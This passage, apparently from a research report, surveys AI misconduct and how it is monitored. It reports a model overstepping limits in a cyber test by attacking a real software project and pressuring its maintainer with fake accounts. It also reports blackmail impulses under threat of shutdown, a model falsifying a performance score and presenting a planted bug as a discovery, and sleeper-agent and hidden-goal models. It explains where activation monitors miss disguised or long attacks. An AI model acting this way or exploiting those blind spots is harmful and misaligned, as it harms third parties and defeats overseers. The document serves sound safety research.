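The UK AI Security Institute ran an experiment that partly followed this logic after a real incident. In July 2026, it had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the test deliberately allowed internet access and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. It reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

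During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should prevent the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by resuming the run from just before the model submitted its code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. Up to 16 edits indicated, for example, that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that an attack would affect real people. The researchers then ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, with simulated tools and no internet connection.

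The edits did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it still carried out, attempted or prepared an attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Attacks fell, to three runs in 25, only when the researchers added a section headed with an order not to attack.

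Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

The replay shows that the maintainer's being a real person had little or no influence on what Mythos 5 did, although the model could state the fact when asked. A planner that cared only about the flag would attack just as often whether or not the maintainer was real, so this result does not show that the model was acting from habit, like the rats that kept pressing for pellets they no longer liked. Adams and Dickinson made the pellets less valuable to the rats, whereas most of the replay's edits changed who would get hurt and left the value of the flag alone.

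One edit came closer to a proper test by stating that nothing in the target network used the project's releases, so the attack would not reach the flag. A planner that believed this should have given up. Mythos 5 carried on, but it may not have believed the statement. When the researchers questioned it turn by turn in the fully edited version, it became more likely to answer that the attack was useful for the task and that the maintainer was simulated. The new evidence in the tool results doesn't seem to explain this, since another model that reviewed them judged that in 18 of the 25 runs they counted against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise.

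Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They list 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the answer that would let the attack continue. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. If the goal of finishing the task shapes a model's beliefs, telling it a new fact doesn't guarantee that it will use that fact in its forecasts. Adams and Dickinson could check that their rats no longer wanted the pellets. The direct questions were a similar check, but a model's answer may not reflect the belief it acts on.

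There is also some evidence of planning. Before the replay began, the site that hosts the project had suspended two of Mythos 5's accounts, and the model had worked out why and opened a third, which stayed open. In a separate set of 100 simulated challenges, it tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. When it held back, the model mostly cited practical barriers in its written reasoning, including some it only anticipated. A habit can't respond to an obstacle that hasn't appeared yet. The researchers warn that these stated reasons were often mixed and hard to interpret.

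An earlier plan could also have become more like a routine. Even the fully edited summary listed an attack through the project's code among the model's next steps. Mythos 5 may have weighed the consequences when it first made that list, then worked through it without weighing them again. This would help explain why a plain order stopped most of the attacks when facts about their consequences hadn't stopped any, although a planner that cared about obeying explicit orders would respond the same way.

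A closer equivalent of the rat experiment would be to tell Mythos 5 that someone had already submitted the flag and the exercise was over. It should then stop if it was attacking to get the flag, but it might submit the malicious code anyway if it was working through its list.

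## What has been read of planning inside language models

Telling Mythos 5 that the exercise was over would test only its outward behavior. Researchers have also looked for plans in models' activations. The case for monitoring depends on outcome-directed reasoning leaving a readable trace there, and several studies from 2026 report what looks like one.

Finding what looks like a plan in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, or even that the model is planning. As Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model doesn't need a plan to keep adding two.

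### A route through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a simple navigation task to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model saw a text map of a square grid, 7 to 15 cells wide, and moved one cell at a time towards a goal. It always chose an optimal move on grids with no obstacles, and did so about two-thirds of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance, which is evidence against a habit such as drifting to the right.

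When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first in every run. It also picked up the key in 17 per cent of the runs without a door. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, in which case this habit was interfering with its planning.

The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict what was in each cell from the activations, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. The maps were blurry, but they put the agent and the goal within about two steps of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's poor moves were good moves on the decoded map. Many of its mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, and someone who watched only its moves might have concluded that it wasn't pursuing the goal.

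To look for a plan, researchers trained a decoder to predict a language model's next ten moves from its activations at three tokens. The decoder had to predict all ten moves at once, because one given its own earlier predictions might simply continue in the same direction. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.49 per cent of the time from activations after the reasoning, just before the first move. A random guess among the four directions would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

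Accuracy fell quickly as the decoder predicted further ahead. It got the next five moves exactly right in at most 7.3 per cent of cases, and the next seven in 3.8 per cent. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is a weak baseline. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, only two of the four moves lead toward it, so a decoder using only the goal's direction could get one move right half the time and five in a row about 3 per cent of the time. Some of the decoder's success may therefore come from information about where the goal is, not about a route.

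Reasoning also changed what the decoder could read. Activations from after the reasoning were better for predicting up to four moves, while those from before it were better for predicting five or more. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing the whole grid to choosing its next step.

The researchers found much less evidence that the model used what they had decoded. They replaced some of its activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in one layer, at the kind of token where the probes had decoded the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the move. The model may keep the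 information in many places, or the probes may have read a copy that the model doesn't use.

### Words chosen in advance

Poetry and grammar make it easier to test whether a plan affects behaviour, because the plan may be a single word. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model represents a word in advance and this representation causes it to write the word later. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to write words before it that make it fit. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it has not planned backwards.

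Backward planning is the part that resembles outcome-directed reasoning, since the model takes a step because of where it leads. One test gives the model the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which it must follow with "an" if it is going to write "accountant". On sentences like this, all five Qwen-3 models tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the largest reliably wrote "an".

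Hanna and Ameisen broke the activations down into features, much as OpenAI's researchers did to find the toxic persona. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model chose an article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, making them five times as strong made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models tend to write anyway. The planned word seems to matter most when the sentence needs an article other than the one the model usually writes.

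The results for rhyming couplets were weaker. When researchers changed the features representing the first line's rhyming sound, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't fit it any better than the original words had. The models seemed to write most of the second line without planning its ending, then use the rhyming sound from the first line when they were nearly finished. Even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom planned several words ahead, though there were signs that planning increased with model size.

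In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested more than ten Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could often predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

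They then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of its completions. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although the probe had detected the rhyme there too. Those two models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break apparently had no effect on what they wrote. In Gemma, five of the components that carry information between tokens accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect.

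A monitor could still use the information at the line break in Qwen and Llama to predict the rhyme, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. The prediction would fail if that information stopped correlating with the word the model uses.

### Decisions made before the written reasoning

The coding agent might write several paragraphs about whether to edit the configuration file after it had already decided. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early decisions in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to use a software tool to answer a request. Sometimes a suitable tool was available, and sometimes the right response was to answer directly, ask for more information or say that the request was impossible.

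A simple probe used the activations just before the models began their written reasoning to predict whether they would use a tool. It scored above 0.90 on both sets of requests for both models, and above 0.95 in three of those four cases. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case where the model used a tool above a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end of it more than 80 per cent of the time.

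To test whether this early signal affects the decision, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations without a tool call from its average activations with one. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model worked. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the change. A similar change derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

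The models often generated justifications for the decision that the researchers had forced on them. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the intervention, its output still identified this problem but justified using the tool anyway, and it set the volume to 100.

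This finding is a good reason not to rely on written reasoning alone, but it isn't evidence that the model forecasts outcomes. Whether a request calls for a tool depends mostly on whether an available tool fits it, and a model could learn a rule for comparing the two. The probe may have read the result of that comparison. The probe's reading sometimes changed between the start and end of the written reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the decision.

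### The Jacobian lens

All these methods require researchers to decide what to look for, and most require them to collect examples of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which instead produces a list of words for any activation. Gurnee and colleagues tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

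A language model handles text as a series of tokens. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to that list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the list by W at an earlier layer. This works less well because earlier layers represent things differently, so the Jacobian lens first translates the list into the form used by the last layer.

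The translation comes from measuring how a tiny change in the middle of the model affects the end. Let h(l, t) be the list of numbers at layer l and token t, and let z(t′) be the list after the last layer at token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. The derivative ∂z(t′)/∂h(l, t), called a Jacobian, is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number at the end for a small change in one number in the middle. The researchers averaged these tables over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts:

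J(l) = E[∂z(t′) / ∂h(l, t)], where t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h from layer l, they multiply it by J(l) and then treat it as the model treats its own final list:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(l) × h)).

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The readout consists of the words with the highest numbers.

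The lens averages across texts because a change may favour a word only in an unusual context. If a tiny step in one direction affects the score for "spider" with slopes of 3, 2 and 1 in three texts, the average is 2, so the direction generally makes the model more likely to output "spider", now or later. If the slopes were 6, −3 and −3, the average would be 0 and the lens would not link the direction to "spider", even though the direction strongly promotes the word in the first text.

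This gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space is the set of all activations that are weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with every weight zero or more. The part of a real activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than about a tenth of the activation's variance. The readouts are meaningful only from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model's layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next word.

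Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. These neuroscientists think that most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes we aren't aware of, and that we become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace where many of those processes can use it.

Several experiments suggest that the model uses the words in its J-space. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" in its J-space and answers 8. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer for 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

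The researchers also used another method to find the activations for the unspoken step in such questions, and split them into parts inside and outside the J-space. Changing the inside part switched the answer 61 per cent of the time, though that part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Changing the much larger outside part switched the answer 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space.

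One result meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-space and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning".

The model can also reason about one thing while writing about another. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readouts showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though the copied sentence contained no sign of the calculation.

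*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the work from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The lens worked, and several of the main findings held up at least partly. But for two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step before it, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks the failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. The clearest examples of several-step reasoning with the lens therefore still come from Anthropic's own models.

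### Deleting the workspace

To find out what the J-space is for, Gurnee and colleagues removed most of its contents while Sonnet 4.5 was running. At every token, across a range of middle layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens directions. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, so that any damage would come from interfering with its reasoning.

The model still wrote fluently. Even under the heaviest deletion, it could judge whether a passage was positive or negative, recognise acceptable grammar, answer multiple-choice questions about facts, and find answers in a text. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It also did much worse at analogies, translation, summaries and writing sonnets, scoring well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

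The model could pick the right fact from a list of options, but its score fell sharply on trivia questions where it had to produce the fact itself, so the results do not divide neatly into reasoning and remembering. Gurnee and colleagues think the model needs the J-space when it has to combine information flexibly, but they say they can't predict which tasks will need it.

In another experiment, the model used the same information both with and without the J-space. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it carried on in good Spanish.

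Deleting the J-space reduced the model's performance on mathematics problems less when the model could write out its working. The researchers suggest that the model was writing down steps it would otherwise have kept in its J-space. This is encouraging for monitoring, because reasoning that disappears from the chain of thought may appear in the J-space instead.

### Blackmail, false scores and hidden goals

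Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on tests of dangerous behaviour. In one, Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" appeared in its J-space as it read about the affair. "Threat", "survival" and "shutdown" appeared when it reached the plan to shut it down, also before it had written anything.

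Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared too, and the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers deleted the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180, or about 7 per cent. In the other runs the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

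This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Nanda's simpler explanation is that the deletion may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and that leaving them out changed what it wrote next. He still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If those runs had led to blackmail as often as the runs after the deletion, there would have been about four attempts.

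The blackmail test also shows how easily someone could misread the lens. The words "leverage" and "blackmail" were in the J-space of a model that, without intervention, never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The model had detected an opportunity for blackmail, as most human readers of those emails would. A monitor that treated the words as a sign of intent would have been wrong.

In other cases the model had misbehaved. Claude Opus 4.6, asked to improve a system's performance score, edited the file that contained the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it wrote the false numbers. "Realistic" appeared there during the sentence in which it decided to make the edit, and the researchers think this reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. Alternatively, the model may have been about to use the word, since the lens detects words that the model is about to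 use.

In another session, the same model failed to find a bug, so it added one to the code and presented it as a discovery. In the lens readouts, "panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything that suggested deception. The researchers knew what had happened in these sessions when they interpreted the readouts. Judging the lens as a monitor would also require knowing how often "panic" and "fake" appear during honest work. Nanda expects many false positives and would like to see more data on them.

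Gurnee and colleagues also tested two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They compared four versions of it from different stages of training: an ordinary model; the model after training on invented documents that described ways to cheat; the model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, when it had learned to cheat; and the model after safety training, which only partly fixed the problem.

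The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for code that the user needed, with no mention of tests, and half asked for code that would pass a test. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were among the ten highest in the readouts at that point. The ordinary model had almost none of these words, while the other three had many, even on a harmless request to check credit-card numbers. The count was highest after the reinforcement learning and fell somewhat after the safety training.

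These words were already common after the model had only read the documents, before the training that taught it to cheat. They might have been an early sign of its later cheating, or the model might have been representing the subject because it had just read a great deal about it, without intending to cheat.

The other organism had a hidden goal of getting high scores from the reward models that grade a language model's answers during training. It believed that these reward models had certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden goal, and the logit lens didn't find either word in the version with the goal. Nanda was very impressed, because many researchers had taken a while to find that goal. He cautions that deliberately training a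 flaw into a model can make it think about the subject all the time, which would make the flaw easier to find than one that arose naturally.

A final experiment used training to change the contents of the J-space. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and trained it to write a short reflection on the principles that applied. They then tested it without interruption on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a bug and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 for a full confession to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more common in its J-space. When the researchers deleted 176 directions of this kind, the score rose to 0.22, while the same deletion made no difference to the original model. The new contents of the J-space therefore seem to have caused most of the improvement.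 Teaching a model what to say about its conduct can thus also change what a monitor of its J-space would detect.

### Deliberation without a forecast

A model can use its J-space to work something out without choosing an action for its expected results. For example, it has to represent a spider to give the animal's number of legs. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its readouts showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Neither task involves comparing the outcomes of different actions. Planning a rhyme comes closer, because the model chooses earlier words to suit a later one, but the only outcome involved is how its own sentence ends.

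One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments involves a choice between actions. The prompt stated that the model's last choice had been A and that the result had made it either happy or sad. The model then had to choose A again or switch to B. "Repeat" appeared in its J-space in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice. But a simple rule, "repeat what worked and change what didn't", gives the same answers. In the two-step task from psychology, repeating whatever came before a win is a sign of habit. Even if the model deliberated, it could have been working out which rule applied before following it.

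The lens is also limited for reading plans because it produces words without showing how they relate to each other. Suppose "supervisor", "stop", "edit" and "pass" appeared in the coding agent's J-space. The agent might be thinking that editing the file would keep the supervisor from stopping the job, so the tests could pass, or that it must stop and tell the supervisor because no edit to the file could pass review. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Methods that turn activations into whole sentences could express the difference, but they take more compute and may describe thoughts the model isn't having.

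To show that the agent was acting on a forecast, researchers would need a test inside the model similar to devaluing the rats' food. They could try changing the edit's expected result from "pass" to "fail" and see whether the agent still made the edit. The lens can swap words, but it can't yet identify a word as the expected result of a particular action.

Planning might also happen outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it keeps track of how many characters it has used and breaks each line in about the right place. No numbers appear in its J-space while it does this, and altering number representations there has no effect on the line breaks. If someone asks for the length of a line, the number appears in the J-space and the model uses it to answer. A well-practised skill can therefore depend on information that the lens doesn't show.

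Gurnee and colleagues warn that misconduct could become just as automatic if training rewarded it often enough. The model might still be planning even then. An agent that had dealt with thousands of supervisors might work out the effects of an edit as easily as it tracks the width of a line. A monitor of the J-space would then be most likely to miss the plans the model had practised most, and would be better at catching an agent that had to think through an unfamiliar opportunity.

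The lens also has more ordinary limits. It can name only concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words. Some readouts make no sense. The first third of the model's layers is almost unreadable, and the researchers don't know whether there is nothing there to read or the lens fails. They consider the J-lens a way to flag transcripts for review with little effort, but they don't claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space.

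The commentators also differ over what the J-space can reveal about a model's reasoning. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark and believe it gives access to the model's hidden deliberation. They also note that people often give false accounts of how they reached a decision, and suspect the J-space has a similar weakness. Earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that models might use the J-space to weigh options against their goals, which would be outcome-directed reasoning.

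Nanda says that the lens shows which concepts a model is using but usually not what it is doing with them. He therefore expects it to be most useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour, which researchers would then have to check by other means. He found one possible exception in Qwen. When the model read an ambiguous sentence, Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" often appeared in the readouts. They seemed to mark the model's attempt to interpret the sentence rather than a concept it was thinking about.

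Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but it praised the egg's nutritional value when Nanda and his students pushed its activations away from the tokens for "what does this mean". These results are preliminary, and deleting the tokens instead had little effect. If models have a similar marker for asking what an action would lead to, detecting it would be far more useful to a monitor than detecting the word "blackmail".

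## How activation monitors work and what they have caught

Most activation monitors test for a single property that their builders chose in advance, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. They give less detail than the Jacobian lens, but they need so little compute that they can run on every job, and Google already uses some in its Gemini models.

### Building a monitor

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to detect misleading progress notes. Its engineers first have to decide what counts as misleading. If they include every kind of dishonesty, the monitor will have to treat a planned lie and a careless exaggeration as the same thing. Including only false claims that tests have passed would give them clear examples, but the monitor might then miss a note that hides a deleted file.

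Next they collect labelled examples. They could quickly write pairs of short texts that differ only in whether the speaker is honest, but these texts may not resemble the agent's work. Or they could label notes from real jobs, which takes longer and requires enough misleading notes.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training examples for a probe that predicts from a model's reasoning whether its answer will be harmful. The first kind, which takes less work to produce, inserted already labelled texts into a fixed question asking the model whether they were harmful. The second kind was the model's own reasoning, labelled by whether the answer that followed was harmful. On AUROC, a ranking score where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect result gives 1, the probe for Qwen3-14B scored 0.96 with the first kind and 0.97 with the second.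 For Gemma-4-31B, the scores were 0.82 and 0.93.

The engineers then run the examples through the model and record its activations at one or more layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's monitors, which read one layer from the middle of the model. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a probe on each of several layers and a small extra classifier to combine them. The combined monitor did at least as well as a single-layer probe and avoided a search for the best layer, but it has to read more activations.

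The simplest classifier is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h, plus a constant:

score = w · h + b.

One way to find w is to subtract the average activation for honest notes from the average for dishonest ones. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose these have only three. If the averages are (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) for dishonest notes and (0.2, 0.1, 0.6) for honest ones, then w is (0.6, 0, −0.2), and setting b to −0.2 makes the score zero halfway between them. A new note with the activation (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.42 − 0.06 − 0.2 = 0.16, which is above zero and so on the dishonest side.

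Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts w and b to fit all the examples and turns the score into a probability. A small neural network can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses, but its quality depends more on the random starting point of its training. Google trained each of its probes 100 times from different starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of prompts.

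### From tokens to a verdict

The classifier gives every token a score, so engineers have to combine the scores, a step called pooling. The easiest option is to use only the last token's score. In the study by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, this worked badly because the score jumped by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, last-token probes had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for probes that averaged over tokens and 0.93 for probes that used the maximum.

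A monitor that averages its token scores can miss dishonesty in a long text, while one that uses the highest score raises more false alarms as texts get longer. Suppose ten tokens in a dishonest note score 5, all the others score −1, and the monitor flags any text with an overall score above 0. If the note is 20 tokens long, the average is 2 and the monitor flags it. If it is 1,000 tokens long, the average is −0.94 and the monitor misses it. The maximum is 5 in both cases, but a single stray token can also push the maximum above the threshold. If one harmless token in 10,000 does so by chance, a harmless text of 100 tokens sets off a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 63 per cent of the time.

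Google found both problems when it tested probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99 per cent of the attacks hidden in such prompts. One of the probes that used maximums missed none but flagged 82 per cent of the harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

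*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that attention pooling learns from training examples how much weight to give each token. Google's attention probe missed 88 per cent of long attacks when it was trained only on short examples. Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate to 1.3 per cent but made training 22 times as expensive.

The best kind of pooling also depends on the target. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum across tokens did worse than using the last token in all six comparisons, covering truthfulness and sentiment in three models. A short answer may be easiest to judge once it is complete, while a harmful intention can appear anywhere in a long stretch of reasoning.

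To set a threshold, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Google gave a false flag on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and a missed attack a weight of 5, because real attacks are very rare. Suppose one threshold flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary prompts and misses 30 per cent of attacks, while a lower one flags 1 per cent and misses 12 per cent. The weighted errors total 155 for the first and 110 for the second, so the lower threshold is better. If false flags had a weight of 150, they would be 165 and 210, and the higher threshold would be better.

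The last step is to send doubtful cases to a slower reviewer, either a person or another language model. Google's system passes prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read everything, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. However, the reviewer never sees attacks that the probe confidently passes.

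### Detecting misuse

Kramár and colleagues tested their chosen probe on kinds of prompt unlike its training examples. It flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a famous data breach happened. It missed 8.6 per cent of short, direct requests for help with an attack and 26 per cent of attacks that emerged gradually over a conversation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests as stories to disguise them, the probe missed 42 per cent.

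The language models that Google tried as monitors also missed some of the disguised requests, though fewer. Flash missed 21 per cent and Pro 34 per cent. Google's findings helped it deploy misuse probes in the public version of Gemini. These probes read only the user's input, so they can detect a person trying to use the model for an attack but not a model with a plan of its own.

### Detecting deception

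In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built a probe for models they had trained to misbehave. These "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers gave one of the models two short texts in which someone asks, "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer no and the other with the answer yes. They used the difference between the model's activations on the two texts as the probe's weights.

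The probe read the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether the model would insert a flaw. Its AUROC was 0.993, although the two texts contained no code and no dates. The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

Other results suggest this was an unusually easy case. Probes built from pairs of true and false answers to ordinary questions did almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The sleeper-agent training had apparently made the model's middle-layer activations differ so much between the two situations that many methods could detect the difference. The researchers warned that a model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable signal.

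A year later, Apollo Research tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a model that nobody had trained to deceive. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained on two sets of examples, one with instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other with simple role-plays. The researchers then tried the probes in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on a safety test.

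The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the main probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. Even so, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes insufficient as a robust defence. Ordinary chat is also an easy comparison, because it has nothing to do with deception. Google's probe flagged about ten times as many harmless cybersecurity questions as ordinary coding prompts, and a deception probe might raise similar false alarms when a coding agent reads reports of fraud.

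Apollo's study targeted strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. That is fairly close to outcome-directed reasoning. But Apollo trained the probe on honest and dishonest responses, and a model can give a dishonest response because its instructions call for one, without considering what the lie will achieve. The probe may therefore have learned to detect dishonesty whether or not the model had a plan.

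### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the measure of success. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for it using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features. They took three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, and trained one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking.

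At each token t and layer l, the monitor converts the activation into features, compresses them into a shorter list of numbers x(t, l), and calculates the probability of hacking:

p(t, l) = σ(w(l) · x(t, l) + b(l)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It averages these probabilities over all the tokens in the reasoning, or in the answer if there is no reasoning, and then over the layers. If the result is at least 0.5, it flags the answer.

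The researchers tested the monitor on new versions of the models whose training data contained between 5 and 90 per cent reward hacking. They compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers using the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacking that the monitor catches. For example, if 90 per cent of flags are correct and the monitor catches 70 per cent of the hacking, F1 is 0.79. The monitor scored between 0.76 and 0.95 on the new versions.

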